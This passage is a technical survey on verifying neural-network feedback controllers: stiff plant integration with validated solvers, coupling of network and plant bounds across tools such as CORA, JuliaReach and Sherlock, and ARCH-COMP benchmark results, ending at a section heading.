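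Kirlinger and Corliss (1991), in *On Implicit Taylor Series Methods for Stiff ODEs*, call a system stiff if its Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of f with respect to the state) has eigenvalues with very negative real parts next to eigenvalues of moderate size. The plant of the two-neuron loop has eigenvalues -1000 and 0.5. Ordinary explicit solvers, which compute the next state directly from the current one, also need tiny steps on such systems, because longer steps amplify small errors. Implicit solvers avoid this by solving an equation for the next state. A validated solver must also pass the Picard test, a restriction that Kirlinger and Corliss describe as severe and unrealistic.

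The restriction comes from using the size of the derivative and ignoring its sign. L would be the same if the equation were y' = +1000(y - u), even though its trajectories would diverge.

### Growing bounds around converging trajectories

Short steps are not enough. Suppose y is only known to lie in an interval of width w, and a solver evaluates the Euler formula in interval arithmetic with h = 0.0005:

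y⁺ = y - 0.5(y - u)

The first y contributes a width of w and the second contributes 0.5w, so the new interval is 1.5 times as wide as the old one, even before the solver adds the remainder. After 200 steps, which make up one control period, the interval is about 10^35 times as wide as it was at the start, while the distance between the true trajectories has shrunk by a factor of about 10^43.

This is dependency loss again, because the formula contains y twice. The solver can remove it with a mean-value form, which evaluates the formula at the midpoint of the interval and adds the formula's derivative times the deviation from the midpoint. Here the derivative is 1 - 0.5 = 0.5, so the width halves. The remainder adds 0.25w if the interval is centered on u, for a total of 0.75w. The enclosure now shrinks, but more slowly than the true set, whose width falls to 0.61w.

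With several state variables, the bounds also grow because of the wrapping effect. Imagine a square set of states that rotates without changing size. If the solver covers it with an upright box after each step, the box has to be wider than the square, and the next step rotates the whole box, including the excess. A full turn makes the box 16 times as wide if it takes eight steps and about 515 times as wide if it takes 1,000, although the true set has returned to where it started. Stiffness makes this worse because it forces the solver to take many short steps.

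In the TORA benchmark, the position and velocity of the cart on a spring rotate in this way, completing a full turn about every 6.3 s. Over the 20 s of the ReLU version, enclosing the possible states in a new upright box after every tiny step would multiply the box's width by up to 485 million.

Solvers limit the wrapping effect by letting the box turn with the set. Walawska and Wilczak (2015), in *An implicit algorithm for validated enclosures of the solutions to variational equations*, store the main part of the set as a parallelepiped, which a linear map transforms exactly, and collect the small errors of each step in a second box with its own coordinate axes. Choosing those axes is called preconditioning. Walawska and Wilczak make the axes perpendicular again at each step with a QR decomposition, which splits a matrix into a rotation and a triangular part. Without this step, a stiff plant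 would soon make the axes almost parallel, because it shrinks the fast direction to almost nothing, and a box with nearly parallel axes encloses errors in other directions poorly. Zonotopes and Taylor models also limit wrapping, by recording how each state depends on the initial uncertainty.

### Taking longer steps

The techniques so far control the width of the enclosure but still limit the step to 0.001 s. *An Effective High-Order Interval Method for Validating Existence and Uniqueness* (Nedialkov, Jackson and Pryce, 2001) calls step length a major difficulty of the first phase and proposes a higher-order enclosure. The solver predicts the motion during the step with a Taylor polynomial of order m, adds a small interval for the error, and tests only whether the next term of the series fits inside that interval. For the actuator, the next term contains the factor (1000h)^(m+1)/(m+1)!, which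 must be less than 1. With m = 20, this allows steps of up to 0.0087 s.

At that length, the remainder is so large that the enclosure grows. With only the order-20 expansion, the enclosure shrinks for steps below about 0.0064 s. An implicit method can reduce the remainder. Walawska and Wilczak first compute an enclosure with an ordinary Taylor expansion and then correct it with the Hermite-Obreshkov formula, which matches Taylor expansions from both ends of the step. At order 20, the formula's remainder is about 185,000 times smaller than that of the Taylor expansion. For a fixed error per step, this permits steps up to 53% longer at order 6 and 74% longer at order 16, but at no order more than about twice as long. On the actuator, the correction keeps the remainder from limiting the step up to 0.0087 s, where the test for the rough enclosure becomes the limit.

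The table shows how far each technique gets on the actuator, for an interval of y centered on u.

| Method | Longest step at which the enclosure still shrinks | Steps per control period |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Picard test and Euler's method in mean-value form | 0.00067 s | about 150 |
| Higher-order enclosure and Taylor expansion, order 20 | 0.0064 s | 16 |
| The same with the implicit correction | 0.0087 s | 12 |
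| Exact solution of the linear equation | no limit | 1 |

Raising the order further lengthens the step only slowly. Covering the whole control period in one step would take an order of about 270. Walawska and Wilczak likewise conclude that the step is limited mainly by the search for a rough enclosure. The best general method they know for finding one is not designed for stiff systems, and they consider it an open challenge to build a rigorous stiff solver that needs no special knowledge of the system.

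Earlier validated Taylor solvers used implicit formulas only in the second phase. DynIbex, a tool by Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot, can also use an implicit Runge-Kutta formula in the first. A later paper, *Runge-Kutta Theory and Constraint Programming* (2018), extends DynIbex with a scheme meant for stiff problems and tries it on a stiff model of an oil reservoir.

Another approach uses the sign of the derivative. The logarithmic norm measures how fast two nearby trajectories can separate, and unlike the Lipschitz constant it can be negative. If it is at most μ everywhere in a region, two trajectories in that region that start a distance d apart are at most d·e^(μt) apart after time t. For the whole plant of the two-neuron loop, μ is about 0.5, so distances grow by at most 5% in a control period. The same bound with the Lipschitz constant of 1000 allows growth by a factor of 10^43.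 Zhang and Yap use logarithmic norms to tighten their enclosures, and change the coordinates if the norm is positive. But for a nonlinear plant, the solver must first find a region that the trajectories do not leave, which is again a rough enclosure.

The last row of the table is possible because the actuator is linear and has an exact solution:

y(t) = u + (y(0) - u)e^(-1000t)

Kirlinger and Corliss report that a thesis by Kreuser extended this idea to plants that are a linear system plus a milder nonlinear term. Kreuser computed the exponential of the linear part symbolically and used it to obtain the rough enclosure without the step-size restriction. The approach does not cover strongly nonlinear plants.

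### How the controller adds to the difficulty

In an ordinary stiff problem, the fast motion occurs once, at the start, and the solution is smooth afterwards. A sampled controller restarts the fast motion whenever the held input jumps. Suppose a solver is good enough to double its step every time, starting from 0.0005 s. With a constant input, it would cover 2 s in 12 steps. If it had to start again every control period, it would need 8 steps per period, or 160 in total, for a period of 0.1 s, and 1,000 in total for a period of 0.01 s.

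In the two-neuron loop, most of these jumps are small. The first can be as large as 1, because the actuator starts at 0 and the network's first command may be -1. While the controller is saturated, u does not change, and after that it changes by at most about 0.05 per period. A verifier that stores only an interval for u cannot use these smaller limits. If the interval is [-1, -0.9] both before and after a sample, the verifier has to allow for jumps of up to 0.1 in either direction.

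*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a pipeline that bounds the network with CROWN at each sample. It then passes the result as a linear Taylor model to a flowpipe computation, which divides the control period into smaller steps. The solver receives a new input each period.

If the controller acts continuously instead, the network becomes part of the differential equation, and a steep network can make a mild plant stiff. Suppose the actuator is instantaneous and the controller is a steeper version of the one in the example:

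u = max(-1, min(1, -1000x))

For |x| below 0.001, the closed loop obeys x' = -999.5x, which is as stiff as the original actuator. Outside that range, u stays at -1 or 1, and the loop is no stiffer than the plant alone. A solver would have to find the boundary between the two regions and change its step there.

With sampling, u stays constant between samples, so the same controller does not make the plant's equation stiff. A steeper controller instead causes larger jumps in u, and eventually instability. With a control period of 0.1 s, any slope steeper than about -20 makes x overshoot zero and end up farther from it than it started, so the loop no longer settles at zero.

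### Robertson's chemical reaction

The yearly competition among verification tools has a separate category for nonlinear plants, which includes a classic stiff problem. Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026) report the results in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report: Continuous and Hybrid Systems with Nonlinear Dynamics*. The problem, which Robertson proposed, describes the concentrations x, y and z of three chemicals:

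x' = -αx + βyz

y' = αx - βyz - γy²

z' = γy²

The reaction starts from the single state (1, 0, 0), and the tools have to enclose it up to time 40. In all three setups α is 0.4, while β and γ vary:

1. β = 100, γ = 1,000
2. β = 1,000, γ = 100,000
3. β = 1,000, γ = 10,000,000

The fast variable is y. Near the start, where x is about 1 and z is about 0, y settles where αx equals γy², and deviations from that value decay at a rate of about 2√(αγ). That rate is 40, 400 and 4,000 per second for the three setups, while x and z change over seconds.

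The computed range for x + y + z at time 40 must be narrower than 10^-5. All participating tools met this target.

| Tool | Steps in setups 1, 2 and 3 | Time in seconds | Width of x + y + z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariadne | 10,000 / 49,850 / 123,675 | 111 / 450 / 594 | 2.5e-6 / 9.4e-6 / 3.8e-6 |
| CORA | 16,501 / 22,494 / 25,960 | 151 / 239 / 310 | 5.8e-6 / 8.8e-6 / 8.3e-6 |
| DynIbex | 13,949 / 114,836 / 147,066 | 831 / 5,589 / 6,432 | 9.6e-6 / 7.9e-6 / 7.6e-6 |
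| JuliaReach | 33,430 / 170,575 / 320,181 | 25 / 92 / 217 | 1.5e-8 / 1.1e-9 / 6.5e-10 |
| KeYmaera X | 326 proof steps for all three | 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.2 | 0 |

From the first setup to the third, the number of steps grew about tenfold for DynIbex and JuliaReach and twelvefold for Ariadne, but only by 57% for CORA. (Ariadne's 10,000 steps in the first setup are the run length of 40 divided by the maximum step of 0.004 that its developers had set.) In the third setup, the decay rate of y stays above about 1,000 per second, so a solver with the simple Picard test would need at least 40,000 steps. CORA needed fewer, so that test cannot have limited its step size. DynIbex took more than 147,000 steps even though it used an implicit fourth-order formula. But its developers had also set a very small error tolerance to meet the width target, so we cannot tell from the step counts how many steps were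 due to the stiffness and how many to the tolerance.

In the third setup, JuliaReach took 12 times as many steps as CORA but finished sooner, because each of its steps took about 0.7 milliseconds and each of CORA's about 12. The text of the 2026 report, however, describes JuliaReach as having low step counts and a much longer running time in the stiffest case. The same sentences appear in the previous year's report, by Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2025), *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, where they fit the results. JuliaReach took 5,895 to 71,117 steps and 69 to 3,810 s that year. For 2026, its developers switched to another variant of the algorithm and changed the tolerances, and the time for the third setup fell from 3,810 to 217 s. Since this made JuliaReach about 18 times faster on the same equations, the times in the table may partly reflect how well each tool was tuned,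 as well as how stiff the problem is.

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover, and it solved the problem without following the reaction at all. Adding the three equations gives

x' + y' + z' = 0

so x + y + z keeps its initial value forever, whatever α, β and γ are. One short symbolic proof covers all three setups and any length of time. It also shows a weakness of the target. A bound on the sum implies nothing about how accurately a tool knows x, y or z separately, because errors in the three can cancel. JuliaReach, for example, evaluated the sum directly on its Taylor models, which keep track of such cancellations. A safety requirement on a control loop usually concerns individual variables, such as a temperature or a distance, and the proof by KeYmaera X would not help with a limit on y alone.

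### Other stiff test problems

Robertson's reaction is one of ten problems that Tran, Nguyen and Johnson (2015), in *Benchmark*, converted from a test set for ordinary numerical solvers into the input formats of verification tools. The problems come from chemistry, electronics, mechanics and environmental science, and have 2 to 28 state variables. Most are highly stiff.

Two of the ten, an electronic circuit with 15 variables and a chemical reaction with four, were so stiff that Tran and colleagues could not simulate them over the full time span, even with a solver made for stiff equations. The verification tools Flow* and dReach could load and start all ten but could not finish analyzing some of them. Tran and colleagues list possible reasons, including lack of memory, very long time spans, poorly chosen settings and difficulty finding a suitable step length. Both tools did finish analyzing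 a chemical process with six variables over 180 time units. They checked whether the process could reach a small box around the simulated final state, and a "reachable" result from dReach holds only up to its numerical tolerance.

These experiments ran on a laptop in 2015, with one gigabyte of memory for the verification tools, so they provide little evidence about what current tools could do. But they show that stiffness can make ordinary simulation fail too.

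These problems and the Robertson benchmark are stiff, but they have no controller and each run starts from a single state. The TORA and unicycle benchmarks have neural controllers, but their plants have no fast decaying motion and are easy to integrate. None of these results measures how well a tool handles a wide set of states whose fast motion restarts at every sample.

### Replacing fast states by their steady values

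An analyst can often avoid the stiff equation altogether. In the two-neuron loop, y is almost always very close to u, so one can replace it by u and analyze the simpler plant

x' = 0.5x + u

The simpler plant has one fewer state variable and no fast motion, so a solver can cover a whole control period in a single step. But a proof about it applies to the original plant only if the difference between the two is bounded.

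For the actuator, the bound is easy to calculate. Let J be the size of the jump, meaning the distance between y and u at the start of a control period. After a time t, the distance has fallen to J·e^(-1000t). The effect on x is the accumulated sum of these distances, slightly amplified by the outward drift. By the end of the period it is at most

J × 1.0513/1000.5

or about 0.00105J.

The first jump is at most 1 and each later jump is at most about 0.052. In the simpler loop, the distance between two runs grows by at most a factor of 1.0513 per period. If all the errors pushed x in the same direction, they would add up to about 0.0044 over 20 periods. The analyst can therefore show that |x| < 2 holds for the original plant by proving |x| < 1.99 for the simpler one.

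Without the error bound, the conclusion can be false. In the simpler plant, x falls immediately from 1.5 and never exceeds that value. In the original, x first rises to 1.5004. If the requirement were x < 1.5002, the analyst would prove it for the simpler plant even though the original violates it.

Nonlinear plants need more work, because the steady value of the fast variable usually depends on the slow ones and moves with them. Suppose y' = -λ(y - g(x)), where g(x) is the steady value for a given x, and suppose g(x) changes at a rate of at most V. Then

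|y - g(x)| ≤ J·e^(-λt) + V/λ

The first term is the transient after a jump, and the second is the lag of y behind its moving target. The analyst can then analyze the slow equation with y replaced by g(x) plus an unknown disturbance of this size. But V depends on where x goes, which in turn depends on the disturbance. As in the Picard test, the solver can guess a region for x, derive V from it and check that x stays in the region. The step length then depends only on the slow motion.

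Classical results on systems with two time scales are often not enough, because they typically show only that the error vanishes as λ goes to infinity. A proof about an actuator with λ = 1000 needs a numerical bound on the error at that value. The method also fails if the fast variable does not decay, for instance if it oscillates, or if the time scales are not clearly separated.

Van der Hoeven (2018), in *On high precision integration of stiff differential equations*, builds a similar idea into the solver. Taylor methods keep taking tiny steps even after the fast motion has died out and the solution has become smooth, because they compute every coefficient from the current state. For a decay rate of 1000, an error in y reappears in the i-th coefficient multiplied by 1000^i/i!, so even a rounding error soon exceeds the true coefficient. Van der Hoeven's algorithm ignores the current value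 of a variable that has settled and requires that a late coefficient of its series be zero. It then computes the earlier coefficients from the later ones, which makes errors shrink, so the step can grow in proportion to the elapsed time.

To certify the result, van der Hoeven replaces the zero with an interval. If the solution is known to be bounded in a region of the complex plane, a formula by Cauchy limits the size of the late coefficient, and this limit serves as the error bound. The method applies to equations with a diagonal linear part and a polynomial remainder, and works best when the decay rates are well separated. Van der Hoeven had implemented only a toy version without the guaranteed bounds, and he describes efficient validated integration of stiff equations as a long-standing open problem.

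## Combining controller and plant bounds at every control step

A verifier that can bound the network and integrate the plant still has to connect the two results at every sample. This step can make the analysis fail even if both bounds are exact. In the two-neuron loop, computing exact bounds on each part separately proves the requirement |x| < 2 for only 7 of the 20 control periods.

### Two growth factors

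In the middle piece of the controller, u = -x. With an instantaneous actuator, one control period gives

x⁺ = 1.0513x + 0.1025u

Solving x' = 0.5x + u over 0.1 s with u held constant gives e^0.05 for the first number and 2(e^0.05 - 1) for the second.

Suppose x lies in an interval of width w. If we substitute u = -x before bounding anything, we get

x⁺ = (1.0513 - 0.1025)x = 0.949x

so the width shrinks to 0.949w. A verifier that bounds the two parts separately knows only that x lies in one interval of width w and u in another. To find the largest x⁺, it combines the largest x with the largest u, although the largest u belongs to the smallest x. The two contributions now add up instead of partly cancelling, and the new width is

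(1.0513 + 0.1025)w = 1.154w

This error, called dependency loss, compounds with each control period. Over 20 periods in this piece, the true width falls to 0.35 times its initial value while the computed width grows to 17.5 times, so the computed set ends up 50 times as wide as the true set.

Saturation limits u to the range from -1 to 1, but this limit is not enough to make the analysis succeed. The table shows the loop starting from the initial set [0.5, 1.5]. In the third column, the verifier carries forward only the exact range of u. In the last column, it uses the zonotope bound on the ReLU, which keeps the coefficient that x and u share.

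| Time | True range of x | Only the range of u passed on | Shared coefficient kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | [0.47, 1.47] | [0.42, 1.53] | [0.45, 1.47] |
| 0.4 s | [0.41, 1.39] | [0.17, 1.66] | [0.31, 1.39] |
| 0.8 s | [0.33, 1.25] | [-0.24, 2.02] | [0.16, 1.25] |
| 2.0 s | [0.17, 0.72] | fails | [0.04, 0.72] |

### Passing on a function instead of a range

The remedy is to give the plant solver u as a function of the state with an error term:

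u = p(x) + [-e, e]

If p is a straight line with slope s, the width after one period is

w⁺ = |1.0513 + 0.1025s|w + 0.205e

Passing on only the controller's output range means the slope s is 0 and the error e is w/2, so the state's width grows from w to 1.154w in one step. The exact relation has s = -1 and e = 0, and the width shrinks to 0.949w. No line is exact near the kink at x = 1. For x in [0.9, 1.1], the zonotope bound has s = -0.5 and e = 0.025, so the width grows from 0.200 to 0.205. The linear term lets the controller's correction cancel some of the plant's drift, but the error term always adds width.

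A verifier can enclose a single state variable x in a new interval after every control period without losing precision. If there are several state variables, it also has to preserve the dependencies between them from one period to the next, because otherwise the wrapping effect loosens the bounds.

In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) tested both approaches on TORA, the cart with a rotating weight. Their controller had 300 neurons and a control period of 1 s. When they passed only the range of u to the flowpipe tool Flow*, the enclosure became too large to continue after two control steps, although the initial box was only 0.01 wide in each variable. This approach worked on none of their benchmarks. When they passed a polynomial and an error interval instead, they covered all 20 steps on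 TORA.

### Fitting a polynomial to the network

Their tool, Sherlock, finds a new polynomial at every sample:

1. Enclose the current states in a box.
2. Run the network at sample points in the box and fit a polynomial of low degree (2 in all their tests) by least squares.
3. Approximate the polynomial by linear pieces, with a guaranteed tolerance, so that a mixed-integer solver can handle it.
4. Use the solver to bound the largest and smallest differences between the network and the linear pieces. Adding the tolerance gives the error interval.
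5. Insert the Taylor model of the state into the polynomial, add the error interval and integrate the plant for one control period.

The fit in step 2 doesn't need a guarantee of accuracy, because steps 3 and 4 bound its error. For a TORA box 0.1 wide in each variable, Dutta and colleagues obtained an almost linear polynomial. Its coefficients give a variation of about ±0.22 over the box, and the error interval is only ±0.018, so the solver treats less than a tenth of the variation in u as unknown error.

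Sherlock has trouble with large sets, which need a higher-degree polynomial or a wider error interval, and with trajectories that spread apart before they converge. It also has to repeat the analysis for each network output.

ReachNN replaces the regression with Bernstein polynomials. A Bernstein polynomial of degree n is a weighted average of the function's values at n + 1 evenly spaced points. For the two-neuron controller on [0.9, 1.1], the polynomial of degree 2 is

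-0.9(1 - t)² - 2t(1 - t) - t², where t = (x - 0.9)/0.2

Its largest error is 0.025, at the kink. A guarantee based only on the network's steepness is weaker. If the output changes at most L times as fast as the input, the error over an interval of width w is at most Lw/(2√n), which is 0.071 here. This kind of bound works for any activation function but requires a value for L. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021) note in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* that estimates of L tend to be conservative.

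Bernstein polynomials also converge slowly. For a sigmoid on [-4, 4], Xie and Alanwar found that raising the degree from 4 to 64 reduced the polynomials' error only from 0.092 to 0.010.

### Carrying the same variables through the network

Verisig 2.0 and POLAR propagate the Taylor model of the state through the network layer by layer instead of fitting one polynomial to the whole network. A weighted sum of Taylor models is a Taylor model in the same variables, so new approximation errors come mainly from the activation functions. The network's output u is a polynomial in the variables that describe the initial state, plus an interval. POLAR can approximate the activation functions with Bernstein polynomials. Each activation function has only one variable, so the number of sample points does not grow with the number of network inputs.

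Taylor models can still lose the dependency between x and u through their interval remainders. Suppose the Taylor model of x has a remainder of ±ε. Simple Taylor model arithmetic passes that remainder to u = -x as if it were a new, unrelated error. One period then multiplies the polynomial part by 0.949 but the remainder by 1.154. At that rate, a remainder of 0.001 grows to 0.018 after 20 periods and 1.3 after 50.

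Tools therefore try to keep track of individual remainders from step to step. Verisig 2.0 uses preconditioning, a change of coordinates that also limits wrapping in plant solvers. Dutta and colleagues used the Flow* option that keeps remainders in symbolic form, with a queue size of 200.

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant, so it does not need to convert between two kinds of set. Shared coefficients encode how the variables depend on each other, and an ordinary zonotope added to the polynomial zonotope can account for approximation errors. Each time CORA merges terms to keep the representation small, it loses some of the information about these dependencies.

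### Converting between Taylor models and zonotopes

JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, so it has to convert twice per control period. Schilling and colleagues explain the first conversion with an example. Suppose a state variable has the Taylor model

1.7 - 0.5a + 0.4b + 0.6a², with a and b between -1 and 1

The linear terms fit into a zonotope exactly, but a² does not. Since 0.6a² lies between 0 and 0.6, the tool replaces it by 0.3 + 0.3c, where c is a new coefficient between -1 and 1:

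2.0 - 0.5a + 0.4b + 0.3c

The zonotope no longer records that a determines c.

The tool merges generators in the network's output zonotope until each control input has at most one generator of its own and there are no more shared generators than inputs. A zonotope of this form converts exactly into a Taylor model. The tool then combines this model with the original Taylor model of the state, not one converted back from a zonotope. The conversion error therefore enters the plant only through u, and the tool preserves the dependencies among the state variables.

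In the published algorithm, however, the Taylor model of the inputs has its own variables, so the relation between u and x appears to be lost at each sample. If so, this method would still multiply the width by 1.154 per period in the two-neuron loop, which has only one state variable and no other relation to preserve.

Schilling and colleagues compared JuliaReach with Sherlock on six benchmarks. On TORA, which has a single control input, JuliaReach had to split the initial set heavily and took 2,040 s, against 30 s for Sherlock. On the unicycle, with two inputs, JuliaReach took 93 s and Sherlock about 526 s. Sherlock's enclosures diverged on a double pendulum with two inputs and an airplane with six, while JuliaReach completed both. Cutting each dimension of the pendulum's initial set into 30,000 pieces only let Sherlock reach the seventh control period. (Sherlock required a ReLU at the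 output, so Schilling and colleagues changed four of the controllers, including these two. The original specifications no longer held for them, and the comparison covers only the computed sets and the running times.)

Another tool, NNV, exchanged sets between its network analysis and its plant analysis without preserving their dependencies. It ran out of memory on the unicycle.

### Linear bounds and embedding systems

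CROWN-Reach inserts its linear bounds on the network into the Taylor models of the plant, so the plant analysis treats u as a function of the state. If the network curves strongly over the set of states, a linear function approximates it poorly, and the error interval must be wide enough to cover the difference. But the bounds take little time to compute, and the tool can process many parts of the initial set in parallel.

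The tool immrax follows the bounds themselves as if they were the state of a larger system, called an embedding system. For the two-neuron loop, this system has two variables, the lower bound l and the upper bound h. Suppose the controller acts continuously and u = -x. The upper bound can only move as fast as a trajectory that is exactly at x = h, and there u = -h. So

h' = 0.5h - h = -0.5h

and likewise l' = -0.5l. The interval shrinks at the true rate. A version that knew only the range of u would have to use

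h' = 0.5h - l, l' = 0.5l - h

and its width would grow at a rate of 1.5 per second, or by a factor of 20 in 2 s.

The argument relies on u responding to the present value of x. In a sampled loop, u depends on the value of x at the last sample, when a trajectory now at the upper bound may have been elsewhere. Sasaki and colleagues report that immrax supports only continuous feedback and that its developers treated every benchmark as continuous. Replacing sampled feedback with continuous feedback can change the verification result. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that a single pendulum sampled every 0.05 s satisfies the required property, while immrax found a trajectory of the continuous version that violates it.

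| Tool | What the plant analysis receives | Where it loses information |
|---|---|---|
| Sherlock | fitted polynomial in the state, plus an interval | fitting error; separate analysis for each output |
| ReachNN | Bernstein polynomial, plus an interval | slow convergence; estimated steepness |
| Verisig 2.0, POLAR | Taylor model carried through the layers | errors of the activations; remainders |
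| JuliaReach | old Taylor model of the state with a new one for u | link between u and x, apparently |
| CORA | polynomial zonotope with shared coefficients | errors of the activations; merged terms |
| CROWN-Reach | linear bounds inserted in Taylor models | curvature of the network |
| immrax | bounds that move as one larger system | exact shape of the set; no sampling |

### Better polynomials and the limit of the hand-over

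If the remaining excess came mainly from approximating the activations, better polynomials would remove it. Xie and Alanwar tested this by replacing the Taylor polynomials in their polynomial-zonotope method with Chebyshev polynomials and changing nothing else.

Both versions proved the property on the published TORA, cruise control and ReachNN benchmarks tested, and their enclosures agreed to eight significant digits. The versions differed only on larger initial sets. For TORA with a sigmoid controller, the Taylor version completed all ten control periods for initial boxes up to 76 times the published width, and the Chebyshev version up to 102 times. With a tanh controller, the limits were 108 and 181 times. The gain was only 5% for cruise control with a tanh controller, and there was none with a ReLU controller.

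An enclosure can look usable for several control periods before it diverges. With the TORA box at 82 times the published width, the Taylor and Chebyshev sets differed by at most 10% through the fifth period. By the ninth, the Taylor set was 3.6 times as wide as the Chebyshev set, and in the tenth it passed the threshold for divergence.

In Xie and Alanwar's tests on oscillators, the largest initial set that each version could handle differed by only 7 to 22% at degree 4, even though the Chebyshev error bound for a single activation can be up to 16 times smaller. They attribute this to how their method passes sets between steps, collecting remainders in a box aligned with the coordinate axes. On one family of systems, the true sets shrank to a point, but the sets computed by both versions diverged once the box was about 1 wide. They propose a rotating coordinate frame as future work.

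The comparison also depended on how well they tuned the Taylor version. The advantage on these systems was 33 to 38% in their first runs, but fell to 9 to 22% after they gave the Taylor version tighter error bounds.

### Faster control

Engineers usually expect a higher control frequency to improve performance, but it also means a verifier must pass bounds between the controller and plant analyses more times per second. Whether this matters depends on how the precision lost at each hand-over changes with the control period.

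In the middle piece of the two-neuron loop, a shorter period also gives u less time to move x, so bounding x and u separately loses less precision. As the period shrinks, the growth factor over 2 s approaches e³, or about 20. Other losses do not shrink with the period. For example, if every conversion between set representations makes the enclosure 1% wider, the total widening from these conversions depends on how many there are.

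| Control period | Samples in 2 s | True width | x and u bounded independently | Exact coupling, but 1% added per conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 | 0.26 | 11.8 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 s | 20 | 0.35 | 17.5 | 0.43 |
| 0.02 s | 100 | 0.36 | 19.5 | 0.99 |
| 0.002 s | 1,000 | 0.37 | 20.0 | about 7,700 |

(All widths are multiples of the initial width.)

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) measured the effect on an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a camera. The state is the aircraft's distance from the center line and its heading error. A second neural network generates the camera image from the state, so the two networks together form an ordinary controller with a few inputs. The analysis divides the state space into 16,384 cells, computes which cells the aircraft can reach from each cell in one time step, and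 then works backward from the cells outside the runway.

| Control frequency | Cells proved to keep the aircraft on the runway |
|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 90% |
| 2 Hz | 89% |
| 10 Hz | 76% |
| 100 Hz | 0% |
| continuous, with the new method | 84% |

Much of the collapse at 100 Hz comes from dividing the runway into cells. If the 128 cells across the runway cover 20 m, each is about 0.16 m wide. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s with a heading error of 10 degrees moves sideways by less than 0.01 m in 0.01 s. But if any state in a cell can cross into the next cell, the analysis must assume the aircraft may be anywhere in the next cell, including its far edge. In the model, the aircraft can therefore drift sideways by a whole cell every 0.01 s, which is nearly 16 m/s.

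For continuous control, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replace the network near each cell with a linear function of the state plus an error interval. CORA can then integrate the closed loop over a time step that no longer has to match a control period. The linear function must be valid wherever the aircraft goes during the step. That region is unknown in advance, so they estimate it from simulations and enlarge the estimate. They then compute the reachable set and check that it stays inside that region. If it does not, they enlarge the region and try again.

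The 84% verified share is not yet fully proven, because it relies on error intervals estimated from the network's outputs. Two network verifiers could neither confirm nor refute the interval for about 80% of the cells, even though one had a 12-hour time limit. Among the rest, they found a few counterexamples that exceeded the interval by about 5%. Widening all intervals by 10% reduced the verified share to 83%, but most cells remained unconfirmed.

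The comparison also changes both the control timing and how the network's output is represented. According to the paper, the fixed-frequency runs used bounds on the output, while the continuous run used a function of the state. Part of the recovery from 0% to 84% may therefore come from better coupling rather than from continuous control itself.

### CartPole

CartPole, a benchmark in which a moving cart has to balance a pole, has one of the two fastest controllers in the 2026 competition. Its network computes a new output every 0.02 s. From 8 s to 10 s, the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero. So a proof has to cover 500 control periods, while the other benchmarks need at most 50.

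The position and the angle both start between -0.1 and 0.1. The enclosure must therefore become 100 times narrower in the first 400 periods, an average reduction of about 1.1% per period. If the true set shrank at exactly this rate, widening the enclosure by 1.2% at each hand-over would cancel the reduction. A method whose enclosures can only grow cannot prove such a property, however short the horizon.

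Only CORA verified the benchmark, in 227 s, and only after its developers reduced the initial set to 40% of its radius in each of the four state variables, which left 2.6% of the original volume. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" for a benchmark labelled "Balancing", which is probably the same one. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high control frequency is one reason for the difficulty. The tight goal probably contributes too, and the benchmark does not separate the two effects.

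### Plants with their own switches

The analysis so far assumes that the plant follows one smooth equation. Many plants switch between equations by themselves, for example when a gearbox changes gear, a valve closes or a robot's foot hits the ground. These switches can happen at any moment, while the controller's output switches only at sampling times.

Suppose the plant of the two-neuron loop changes its equation slightly when x falls below 1.2. The trajectory from 1.5 reaches this guard after about 0.94 s. Until then, the enclosure that started as [0.5, 1.5] lies on both sides of the guard, and the verifier has to follow both equations. With flowpipe steps of 0.01 s, about 94 successive enclosures touch the guard, each containing states that switch at slightly different times. The verifier can continue from each enclosure separately, which creates many branches, or wrap them all in one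 set, which adds states that no trajectory reaches.

These branches combine with the controller's. If a set touches p plant modes and q activation patterns, there can be up to pq cases in one period and (pq)^k over k periods. In the two-neuron loop, the growth is mild because the states cross both boundaries in order. If we also record the control period in which the plant switches, the number of sequences over 20 periods rises from 15 to 25.

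Impacts are harder to enclose because they make the state jump. For example, a cart might approach a wall at a speed between 0.9 and 1.1 and bounce back at 80% of that speed. If some runs have hit the wall by the next sample and others have not, the possible velocities form two intervals, [-1.1, -0.9] and [0.72, 0.88]. A single interval that covers both is 1.98 wide, about ten times as wide as either. It includes velocities the cart cannot have at that sample, such as zero, and the verifier has to bound the network's response to those too.

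The coupling methods handle the kinks of a ReLU controller without branching, because the network's output is continuous and a polynomial with a small error interval can cover both sides of a kink. Dutta and colleagues cite this as an advantage over a hybrid automaton, where the verifier would have to intersect flowpipes with the guards and lose precision. The same approach fails for an impact, because an impact causes a jump, and any continuous approximation of a jump is off by at least half the jump's height somewhere. For the cart, the error interval would have to be about ±0.9.

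VerticalCAS, the aircraft collision avoidance benchmark, has a discrete-time plant but still involves several kinds of choice. The network issues one of nine advisories, which determines which of nine networks runs next. The pilot then chooses one of up to three accelerations. Over ten steps, this allows up to 3^10 = 59,049 sequences of accelerations, before counting different advisories.

None of the three tools that attempted the benchmark followed all these sequences. They assumed that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or, in CORA and CROWN-Reach, always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. CROWN-Reach also checked at each step that only one advisory was possible, so the network caused no branching in the cases CROWN-Reach proved.

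The result depends on which acceleration the pilot is assumed to choose. With an initial climb rate of -22.5, all three tools proved the benchmark for the middle acceleration, but CORA and CROWN-Reach found a violation for the worst-case acceleration. The original requirement covers every choice the pilot can make, so it is false for this climb rate. With an initial rate of -19.5, CORA and CROWN-Reach also proved the worst case. That proof does not cover every sequence of accelerations, because a different acceleration early on could lead to a different advisory later.

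## Splitting the initial set, the cost of dimension, and retraining

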